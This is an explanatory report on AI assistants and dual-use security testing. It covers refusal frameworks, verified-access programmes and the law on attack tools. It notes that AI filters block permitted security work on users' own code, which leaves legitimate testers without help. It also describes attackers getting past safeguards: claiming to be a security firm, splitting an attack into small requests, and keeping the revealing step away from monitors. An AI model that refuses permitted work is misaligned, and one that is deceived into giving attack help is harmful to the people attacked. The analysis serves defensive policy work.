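The ratings in this table are illustrative and do not come from Irregular. The verdicts follow from the strict rule as stated and from the permissive tree's published decisions on requests with the same or less favourable ratings.

| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based test for one's own date parser | None | Low | Non-expert | Moderate | Quite common | Allow | Allow |
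| Harness for one's own image library | Almost none | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common | Allow | Allow |
| Malformed messages for an industrial controller on a test bench | Meaningful | Medium | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite uncommon | Refuse | Allow |
| Crash-triggering input for a named, unpatched third-party product | Meaningful | High | Expert | Negligible | Quite uncommon | Refuse | Refuse |

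The date parser should be the easiest case, but even here the result under the strict policy depends on a debatable rating. If a rater decides that odd dates don't affect security, the benefit falls to negligible and the policy requires a refusal. The result is also in doubt because one of the framework's worked examples contradicts the rule by listing a request with low risk and moderate benefit as refused under the strict policy.

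Both policies allow the harness for the image library if the risk is rated low. But raters have to assume that the user is an attacker, and a fault in a library that millions of phones use could do a lot of harm. A rater might therefore rate the risk as medium, and the assistant would refuse under the strict policy. It would still help the maintainer of an obscure library, but not the maintainers of the most widely used ones, who have the most reason to test.

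The two policies disagree about the controller. The messages might stop a device without further work, so they contribute meaningfully to an attack. They also help the developer find a small class of faults. The words "on a test bench" shouldn't affect the rating, because anyone can write them. If the developer asks for a harness that sends nothing over a network, the substance of the request changes, and a rater could reasonably lower both the contribution and the risk. If the messages have to go to a real controller, a cautious rater might choose high risk, and the permissive policy might then refuse as well.

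Both policies rule out generating the input for the unpatched product, partly because the framework counts only better protection for the user or the user's organisation as a benefit. A researcher who wants to report the fault to the manufacturer gains almost no protection herself, although her report could benefit everyone who uses the product. An administrator whose company runs the product might need the input to check that a temporary filter works, which would justify a moderate rating.

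The right answer to this request also changes with time. Irregular's 2024 article *Navigating Dual-Use* suggests that a company might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for old ones that most systems have patched. The five dimensions don't include a flaw's age, so raters would have to lower their estimate of the risk as users install the patch.

### Disagreements between raters

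Experts who used the framework sometimes rated the same request differently. For example, they disagreed about whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. The framework's designers recommend combining several people's ratings.

Some of these disagreements make no difference to the decision. Three of the published examples differ only in complexity (apprentice, practitioner and expert), and each policy treats all three alike. Frequency matters more. Changing only the frequency from "quite common" to "quite uncommon" turns one of the middle policy's approvals into a refusal. It is also the rating the designers call highly subjective, because experts rely on what they saw at their own workplaces. The designers suggest using collected data instead, which AI companies could get from their own traffic.

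People assigned all these ratings by hand. A company with millions of users would need a classifier to do it, and Irregular proposes training one on the experts' ratings. Suppose such a classifier got each rating right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent. It would get all five right for only

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent of requests, compared with 81 per cent for the two ratings that the strict policy needs. Many of the mistakes wouldn't change the verdict, but a policy with more dimensions does give the classifier more chances to be wrong.

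### Large tasks in small parts

The framework rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack split across many requests. Each request may contribute very little, even if together they make up most of the attack. Irregular cites GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code, as an example, and concludes that companies also need to check each user's requests together.

Checks across a series of requests are difficult to design for software testing because honest testers also split their work into parts. A maintainer may ask on successive days for a harness, seeds, an explanation of a crash and a regression test. An attacker with a private copy of the library could make the same four requests. Their requests would differ only afterwards, when the maintainer asks for a repair and the attacker asks how to gain control of the program. Such a check could therefore help spot the move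 towards an exploit, but it would give little reason to block the earlier steps.

### Partial answers

An assistant can give a partial answer rather than full help or none. The framework's designers suggest this as a possible extension, based on earlier work at OpenAI.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a way of training a model to judge its answer instead of the user's intent. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational details, or refuse and suggest an alternative. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

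r = h × s.

If a full answer to an ambiguous request scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, its reward is the product, 0.18. A more limited answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so training favors it. In a comparison of two otherwise similar models, this method made answers to dual-use requests safer than training on refusals did. OpenAI used it in GPT-5, which newer models have long since replaced.

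Later evidence suggests that leaving out details isn't enough to make an answer safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. General answers to the ambiguous versions were often still unsafe, because they could reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism without giving instructions. Answers were much safer when the model substituted a safer task and helped with it fully. Small differences in wording also changed how the models responded to ambiguous requests.

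These results depend heavily on AI judgement. GPT-5.4 generated the requests and scored highest for giving answers that were both safe and helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own. Four people checked the quality of the requests.

For software tests, replacing the task with a safer one also seems more useful than leaving out details. A regression test without the triggering bytes can't check for the bug, and a harness with a missing step may not compile. A safer substitute can still do the tester's job. For example, the assistant could give the administrator with the unpatched product a script that checks the installed version, or one that recognises suspicious files without producing any. Such substitutes don't help a maintainer who has to prove that a repair works.

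### Advice and execution

Some companies might let a model explain an action or write code for it, but not carry it out. The framework gives the same ratings whether the model helps with an action or carries it out, and its designers propose this distinction as another possible dimension.

If a model only writes malformed messages for the industrial controller, a person still decides where to send them, while an agent with network access could stop a machine by mistake. But a ban on all execution would make agents much less useful for testing, because they correct their harnesses and property-based tests by running them.

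The ban would also do little against skilled attackers, who can run the code themselves. It would make more sense to let agents run tests on a local copy and block them from sending anything to other machines.

### When a fixed ban makes sense

Blocking by topic is crude, but it can be the better choice when a single mistake would be disastrous. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose that agents should always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide everything else by context. They argue that an agent can't reliably verify a tester's permission, and that unauthorised testing in these four areas could injure people or disrupt society. Their framework covers attacks on websites, and they offer the four areas as a starting point.

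A simple calculation supports them. Let p be the share of requests that come from attackers, and let L be the extra harm from helping one attacker, measured in multiples of the cost of refusing one honest tester. Refusing is better when

p × L > 1 − p.

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and count the harm of refusing one honest developer as 1. If helping the attacker with damaged images does 10 times that harm, the expected harm per request is 0.01 from helping and 0.999 from refusing, so the assistant should help. If helping the attacker with a power station's controller does 100,000 times that harm, the expected harm from helping is 100, so the assistant should refuse, even though 999 of the 1,000 people asking are honest.

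The calculation also shows a gap in Irregular's framework, which estimates how often legitimate users make a request but not how often attackers do. Its designers acknowledge that the ratio of the two may matter more, and they list attackers' frequency as a possible addition.

A fixed ban requires no ratings, and testers can know in advance when they will need another tool. But it works badly when the topic is broad or the filter matches keywords. A ban on requests involving live power-grid systems could be justified, but a ban on the word "payload" would mostly stop people from testing parsers.

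### When stated intent helps

Irregular's reason for ignoring stated intent is that attackers can lie about it. But some attackers are truthful, and an assistant that disregards what they write ignores good evidence. Yuan and colleagues describe an OpenAI policy under which a model should refuse a user who says he wants to blow up a building, even if it would normally give the same general information to anyone.

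Uppaal and colleagues go further, arguing that the amount of help should vary with intent, from full help for a benign request to a refusal or a safer alternative for one that would directly support harm. Most people would treat a request from someone they knew the same way. But the paper's benchmark puts the intent into the wording of each request, and a real attacker can write the benign version. Intent can also be hard to judge from wording alone. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request to exploit a memory fault, which people might reasonably classify in different ways.

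An assistant could refuse requests that state a harmful purpose without giving extra help to those that state a good one. If a user asks for thirty damaged images to crash a hospital's image viewer, the assistant should refuse, even though the files might be identical to the developer's. If another user says the images are for testing his own library, the assistant should give him the same help as someone who offers no reason. An attacker would then gain nothing by inventing a good purpose. The rule would catch only attackers careless enough to reveal their purpose, but it would inconvenience honest testers very little.

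## Deciding by who asks and where the test runs

Under verified access, an AI company checks evidence of users' identity and work, and loosens its safeguards for those who pass. Evidence such as a passport, a company registration and a record of reported bugs, all in the same name, takes more effort to produce than a written claim to maintain an image library. Verified access is one form of differential access, the policy of giving defenders stronger or less restricted tools than the public gets.

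### From application to withdrawal

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes applying as an individual. He does occasional security research, and in September a filter on Claude Opus 5.5 stopped an answer and switched his session to Opus 4.8. He had already run into the filters several times while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. He signed in to Anthropic's verification portal, proved his identity with a government photo ID, filled in a form about his work and listed public evidence, including his blog. Anthropic's safeguards team reviews such applications and emails its decision. Approval covers one account, so a researcher approved on a private account has no extra access at work.

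Citing an Anthropic help page, Van de Meer also notes that the filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. A tester's crash log or seed corpus could therefore trigger the filters even if her own messages look harmless.

Anthropic warns users approved for the programme that they may still run into refusals and blocks, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) therefore overstates what the programme offers when it says security specialists get Claude without its filters in exchange for accepting closer monitoring.

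The calculation used earlier for fixed bans shows what an identity check can achieve. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and helping that attacker does 2,000 times the harm of refusing an honest tester. The expected harm per request is 2 from helping and about 1 from refusing, so the assistant should refuse. Now suppose a check lets through 80 per cent of honest users and 5 per cent of attackers. The attackers' share of requests from approved users is then

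(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.8 × 999) ≈ 0.00006,

or about one in 16,000. The expected harm from helping falls to about 0.13, so the assistant should help. But if half of the attackers pass the check, the harm from helping is 1.25 and refusing is better again. The case for verified access therefore depends heavily on how well it screens out determined attackers. Even when it does so well enough, the check in this example turns away one honest user in five.

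### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, now describes three.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
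| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that vary by tier. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and anything the user says is for a malicious purpose.

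Anthropic does not mention fuzzing in its tier descriptions. Writing a harness for one's own library should count as everyday secure development, which Anthropic says requires no approval. Reproducing a known crash shouldn't need approval either, because it is part of patching it. If a maintainer's request is blocked, they can apply for Defense Access, which covers validating vulnerabilities. Turning the crash into an exploit falls under Red Team Access.

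The ban on denial of service is awkward to apply to some regression tests, because a test for one mail server may also be able to stop other people's unpatched servers. Anthropic doesn't explain how its filters should treat an approved user's request for such a test.

Safeguards sometimes block everyday work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that in November a developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the filters stopped the work and referred him to the verification program. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

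His post got more than 500 points on the programmers' forum Hacker News, but this is one person's experience, and he didn't say which Claude model he used. KIberblick points out that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows security research on systems the researcher owns or operates. The developer was within the rules, but the filter could not verify that the project was his.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

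OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions have hindered honest work, because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" doesn't reveal its purpose. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests.

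OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with two requests. The first was for a proof of concept for a published flaw in web software. For ordinary users, the system either flagged the chat or offered safer substitutes, such as a script that checks which version is installed. For verified users, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused this even for verified users, and only the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went ahead. OpenAI chose these examples itself, but they show what it allowed at each level in May. A tester with a known flaw and a local copy needed the middle level, verified access to GPT-5.5.

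In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, ranking vulnerabilities and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and includes GPT-5.6-Cyber. Organisations in Red can also apply separately for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI doesn't mention fuzzing in its overview either, but it expects its ordinary models to handle secure code review and patching, so writing a fuzzing harness for one's own library should again need no approval.

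Individuals can apply only for Blue, which loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. A researcher who works alone therefore has to choose between OpenAI's strongest model and looser safeguards. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't require that choice.

After OpenAI grants approval, an organisation's administrator still has to enable Daybreak for chosen people or projects, and in the company's coding app the user also has to switch it on. An approved tester who forgets to switch it on will get the ordinary refusals. OpenAI limits all Daybreak work to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

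### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its equivalent in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced more than 650 partners. The partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, inside CodeMender, a Google agent that finds, checks and repairs flaws. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms come first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lets partners simulate authorised attacks, take compiled programs apart and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research.

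| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Daybreak Blue only | Organisations only |
| Work that imitates an attack | Red Team Access or above | Daybreak Red | Authorised threat simulation |
| Checks | Identity or business registration, description of work, account security | Identity, intended use, account security | Background check on the organisation, account security |
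| Work for customers | Separate approval | Separate partner programme | No sharing or resale of access |

Google's programme offers the least to someone who tests a small library. The developer with the thirty damaged images could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI as an individual, but at Google she would need a qualifying organisation. She could still get help with repairs, because any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's public models.

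The companies also differ in how openly they choose members of their programmes for organisations. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (July 2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model. Anthropic lists in detail the documents it accepts for Red Team Access, including the names of certificates for testers.

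### Who gets left out

Those lists favour established companies. A small testing firm that has neither an accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. Someone who works alone writing exploits for bug bounties can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however good her record is.

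Students and hobbyists may have no security work to describe. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, which would help some students. OpenAI doesn't accept individuals under 18, but this probably excludes few maintainers of important software. Both companies require a paid plan, and OpenAI also requires individuals to have a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login.

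Anthropic asks applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the name it is verifying. This is a sensible precaution after XZ Utils, where the attacker used an invented identity. But some honest maintainers have also worked under a pseudonym for years, so their strongest evidence doesn't carry their legal name.

Access also depends on location, since OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user in South Korea describes being locked out after several failed attempts to photograph a national ID card. The user then got an electronic passport but couldn't start a new check to use it. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, which a foreign power company might find hard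 to accept.

Waiting for approval is a smaller problem for most testers. A two-day wait for Defense Access is tolerable, but Anthropic says high demand has made Red Team reviews take longer than the two-week target. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, so a testing firm that applies for Red Team access when it hears of a flaw may not be approved until after the patch is out.

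Users can also lose approval by mistake. In August, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue users affected by the fault. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. One of them reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the system then classed the account as ineligible. A project whose nightly tests depend on a verified model needs a fallback.

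Privacy is the drawback that organisations are likely to weigh most. Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. KIberblick advises companies to involve their privacy and security staff in the decision, because the conversations may describe flaws in their own products. A collection of unrepaired flaws from many companies would also be valuable to anyone who broke into it. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can avoid retention for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles retention exemptions separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include one.

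The companies that make all these decisions also sell the models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor that gets a restricted model months before its competitors gains a commercial advantage. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The money is for defenders of essential services, so it may help a water company more than the volunteer whose software library the company uses.

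### Stolen accounts and approved attackers

An attacker who can't pass the checks may try to take over the account of someone who has. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, which individual Daybreak users must switch on, disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message. The hardware key makes a stolen account "harder and more expensive to create, validate, and resell", according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. The alliance promotes such keys, but its reasoning is sound because nobody can copy the key remotely. But a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

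Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key can be used for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

None of this stops an approved user who turns out to be an attacker. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code, only had to tell the model that it worked for a security company. An identity check would have made that lie harder to pass off, but a government could register a real company and hire testers with real certificates.

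The remaining defence is monitoring, which finds little evidence of an attack while the attacker's requests match a maintainer's. If he then builds the exploit with an open-weight model on his own computer, the AI company never sees the step that would reveal him as an attacker. Monitoring is more likely to work on Red Team members, who may ask for the exploit itself.

### Evidence that the programmes work

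OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, while the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue therefore made almost no difference to this kind of work. It may make a large difference to reproducing crashes or checking patches, which is what it is for, but the test didn't cover those tasks.

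These percentages show that the models comply, but not that the programme protects anyone. OpenAI quotes a customer who says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish some research that earlier models had not managed in weeks. The model's extra training may explain some of the difference, and OpenAI selected the testimonial.

None of the three companies appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many approved users have misused their access, or how much less often the filters interrupt approved testers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from the leading models, but did not separate program members from other defenders. OpenAI could measure part of the difference in refusals with little effort by sending the same harness and crash requests with Daybreak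 switched on and off.

### What the setting can show

An assistant can also look for evidence in its working environment. A coding agent in the image library's repository can see the source code, the existing tests and perhaps the history of changes. It may also know whether it can reach the internet. Users don't have to show identity documents to provide this evidence, so it could help the students and hobbyists whom the verification programmes leave out.

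Published rules rely most on ownership. Anthropic and OpenAI both tie permission to whether the user owns the system or may test it. Anthropic also asks in-house Red Team applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These are mostly promises, which the company can punish people for breaking but the model can't verify during a conversation. In an example OpenAI published, a request to attack a live website contained no proof of who owned the site, so GPT-5.5-Cyber relied on the checks OpenAI had already made on the user.

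For open-source software, ownership would prove little even if a model could verify it. Anyone may download the image library, so an attacker can own a copy just as the developer does. A flaw in either copy also exists in the phones and computers that use the library. Ownership means more for a live server, because an attack affects a particular machine and someone can prove they control it.

A request for another test looks ordinary when the repository already has a test suite, but none of the three companies lists this as a reason to loosen its safeguards. An existing test suite would be weak evidence about who is asking, because anyone who copies a public project also gets its tests. A record of accepted changes is harder to fake, and an AI company could check it by asking a maintainer to confirm a request through the project's official account. Jia Tan, the XZ Utils attacker, would still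 have passed this check, having been a maintainer.

Running tests in an isolated environment with no network target mainly reduces accidents. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work without access to the open internet or sensitive production systems, and to specify which systems and actions they have authorised. Anthropic requires Red Team members to control outgoing network traffic. With such limits, an agent that misreads its instructions can't send malformed messages to a factory. The limits do less against deliberate misuse, since a person can copy the finished file out of the test environment and send it anywhere.

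It also matters who isolates the test machine. A user can describe an ordinary computer as isolated, and a model that receives only text cannot check this. If the AI company runs the machine and blocks its connections, it knows the isolation is real and could reasonably let agents fuzz freely there without asking who the user is, at least for faults that other tools can already find. Jones and colleagues' proposal that agents should always help with obvious practice targets has the same weakness when the user builds the environment, because the user could make a real system look like an exercise.

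OpenAI seems to want to combine these signals with its identity checks. In May, it said it expected to widen access as it became better at verifying who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission. For the image library, this would mean checking the developer's role in the project and running her tests on a machine that can't connect to anyone else's. An attacker would have to fake both, although he could still take the results and use them elsewhere.

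Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when people receive only a fixed type of output, such as a patch or a security alert, and can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's Claude Security tool works this way. It scans a repository and returns a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested repair. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns. A customer could presumably scan a copy of someone else's open-source project and learn about its flaws, but would still have to work out how to trigger and exploit them.

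This arrangement suits a hospital that wants its own software repaired, but it suits a maintainer less well because she also needs a test that checks the patch. If the scanner doesn't supply one, she has to write it herself or ask a model whose filters may block the request.

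## Laws on attack tools and duties to test

UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to test their security measures. *Anpassung des Strafrechts bzgl. der Durchführung von Cybersecuritytests* (2026), a position paper from the German car industry's association, VDA, says an approval authority could refuse to approve a model for sale if it has had no penetration tests. The paper also warns that the testers may be committing a crime, because a car contains software from many suppliers and German law can punish a tester who gets into a component without its supplier's consent.

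VDA has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but other industries face similar tensions. Many countries restrict making and sharing attack tools, while manufacturers are increasingly expected under product rules to use such tools on their own products.

### The Budapest Convention

The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention of 2001. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) contains the treaty's text and the drafters' explanatory report. The treaty requires member countries to pass laws, which bind individuals.

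Article 6 covers anyone who makes, sells, obtains or distributes a device, including a computer program, whose main purpose is to commit one of four offences: breaking into a system, intercepting data, damaging data, or seriously hindering a system. The person must act intentionally and without right, and must also intend somebody to use the device for such an offence.

After long debate about dual-use tools, the drafters chose to ban tools designed or adapted "primarily" for an offence, which they expected to exclude most dual-use devices. A ban limited to tools designed exclusively for crime would have been nearly useless, because prosecutors could seldom have proved that purpose. A ban on every tool, with guilt depending only on the owner's intent, seemed too broad.

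A second paragraph exempts people with other purposes, such as authorised testing. A fuzzer or a folder of damaged images therefore falls outside Article 6 on two separate grounds, since its main purpose isn't crime and the developer doesn't intend it to be used for one. An input that crashes a particular mail server is closer to being covered, because all it does is stop the server, but a maintainer who keeps it as a regression test still lacks the criminal intent.

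According to the explanatory report, a test that the system's owner has authorised isn't a crime under the treaty, even if it seriously disrupts the system. But deliberately sending data without permission, in a form that significantly impairs someone's system, can be an offence. That would cover a person who used a PROTOS packet to knock out a stranger's router.

Countries can opt out of most of Article 6, and those that adopt it word it differently.

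### Belief in the United Kingdom

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending it to be used for unauthorised access, for impairing a computer or for causing serious damage. Obtaining an article for such use is also a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Under section 3A, an "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so both a fuzzer and a single damaged image count. The offence doesn't depend on the article's primary purpose, and there is no separate exception for testing. A developer who makes damaged images to test her own software library doesn't commit it because she has no criminal intention.

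Supplying them to other people is riskier. Supplying an article is an offence if the supplier merely believes it is likely to be used for one of these crimes. Someone who publishes a crash-triggering input while thousands of servers remain unpatched may well expect somebody to misuse it, and the section doesn't define "likely". In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use and whether its maker developed it for crime. The guidance restores some of the treaty's protection for dual-use tools but doesn't bind the courts.

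### Purpose in Germany

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to make, obtain or distribute a program whose purpose is to illegally spy on or intercept data, when this is done to prepare such an offence. Other sections apply the same rule to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers. The maximum sentence was one year when the law took effect in 2007, and it is now two years, according to lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*.

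The government first said the section could cover a program even if crime was only one of its purposes. After the upper house and the security industry objected, parliament's legal committee said courts should follow the Budapest Convention and apply the section only to programs made primarily for crime.

The manager of a security company and a computer science professor in Berlin still thought they might be breaking the law. The company tested its clients' systems with dual-use tools and with malware from anonymous hacker forums. The professor gave students security tools, which strangers could also download from his website. He assumed that a few students misused the tools.

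The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) declined to take up the complaints in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). It read section 202c as covering a program only if someone developed or modified it to commit one of these offences and that aim is outwardly visible. A program isn't covered just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Testers may generally also obtain and pass on real malware if they use it to check a system with the owner's consent.

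The professor was in much the same position as an AI company whose assistant writes fuzz harnesses. Both supply dual-use software to many people and know that a few will abuse it. As the court reads the law, the harness fails the purpose test, so the supplier's knowledge of its users doesn't matter. But under the British law, the supplier's belief can decide the case.

The German wording is also narrower because it covers only passwords, access codes and programs. A damaged image that carries no code is probably outside it.

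### Protection for security researchers

German researchers now worry at least as much about section 202a, which punishes anyone who gets past a security barrier to reach someone else's data without permission, whatever their motive. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from the German Informatics Society, point out that researchers who report a flaw may therefore be confessing to a crime.

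Their main example is an IT specialist who was convicted after investigating a serious flaw in Modern Solution's software. They say the specialist did this to protect customers' data. They place the case under section 202c, but VDA discusses it under 202a. VDA is probably right, since a court in Aachen had to decide whether a password that anyone could read in the software counted as a security barrier, and ruled that it did.

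Asking for permission to test often doesn't work. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the product managers contacted never replied. When an independent researcher in the EU tried something similar, 15 per cent replied, some after months, and about 13 per cent allowed testing without conditions.

In 2024 the German justice ministry drafted a reform meant to separate security research clearly from crime (BMJ, 2024). It would have protected researchers under section 202a. heise's *The new cybercriminal law* explains that the draft left section 202c unchanged because, if the research is legal, preparing for it can't be a crime either. The governing coalition collapsed that November, and the draft never became law.

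The next coalition also promised researchers legal certainty, and the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency has called for it, according to heise's *Hacker Paragraph*. In late August 2026, *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026) still described the reform as overdue.

Petersen and colleagues want the access offence to require an intent to cause harm, and would amend or abolish section 202c. VDA also wants liability to depend on intent, judged mainly by what testers do with the flaws they find. It opposes official accreditation for researchers, partly because malicious hackers would get accredited too. AI companies' verified access programmes have the same weakness, since malicious hackers could get verified too.

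Other countries have moved faster. Petersen and colleagues count seven European states that explicitly allow ethical hacking and two more that waive prosecution under certain conditions. Poland exempts people who act solely to make systems secure. Portugal's law, which dates from December 2025, requires researchers to have good intentions and no financial motive, cause no damage and report promptly. Belgium requires them to use necessary and proportionate methods and report promptly to its national cybersecurity centre.

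The US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was working on a legal defence for researchers, but section 3A still had none in April 2026.

These reforms mainly help people who examine other people's systems. A developer who fuzzes her own library on her own laptop doesn't need them, because she isn't getting past anyone's security.

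### Export controls on intrusion software

Export law has treated testing tools differently than criminal law has. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which CyberScoop describes as a voluntary agreement among dozens of countries, lists weapons and dual-use technology whose export its members should control. In December 2013, the members added items connected with "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

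Software counted as intrusion software if it was specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and if it also extracted or changed data or made a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

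A malformed image that only crashes a library meets neither condition. An ordinary fuzzer isn't specially designed to generate intrusion software, so it wasn't covered either. An exploit that gets past a browser's defences and runs an attacker's code meets the definition. The control on technology caused the difficulty, because a researcher who explained such an exploit to a foreign software company could be exporting the knowledge needed to develop it.

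The EU adopted the new controls at the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department would also have refused most licences for products that included or supported previously unknown exploits. It said in published answers to questions that information about searching for vulnerabilities, including by fuzzing, would remain uncontrolled.

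That didn't satisfy researchers, because their work often continues after the crash. They might have needed a licence to send a foreign company a detailed report, or to discuss an exploit with a colleague abroad. Google warned that it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the wording, writes for Luta Security that the 2013 language unintentionally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and would have caused catastrophic delays for defenders.

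The department never put the proposal into force. The United States took the issue back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. They also narrowed the control on systems for operating or communicating with intrusion software to cover only systems for its "command and control".

The United States published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send the controlled items to most places without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover exports to embargoed countries, or to many government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China. It also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

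Published open-source software is generally outside US export rules, so AFL++ and libFuzzer would be exempt even if the definition covered them. A program built to turn crashes into exploits is much more likely to be covered if its maker keeps it private.

It is less clear how these rules apply to an AI model. A general assistant can write exploits but wasn't specially designed to. A model with extra training in exploit development is a harder case. The June 2026 controls on Claude Fable 5 restricted the whole model and didn't draw this distinction.

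### Who requires tests with malformed inputs

Regulators and standards bodies have meanwhile been telling manufacturers to test more.

| Text | Legal force | What it says about testing |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical device cybersecurity | Recommendation | Submit evidence of testing with malformed and unexpected inputs, and of fuzzing |
| Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding law | Have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure |
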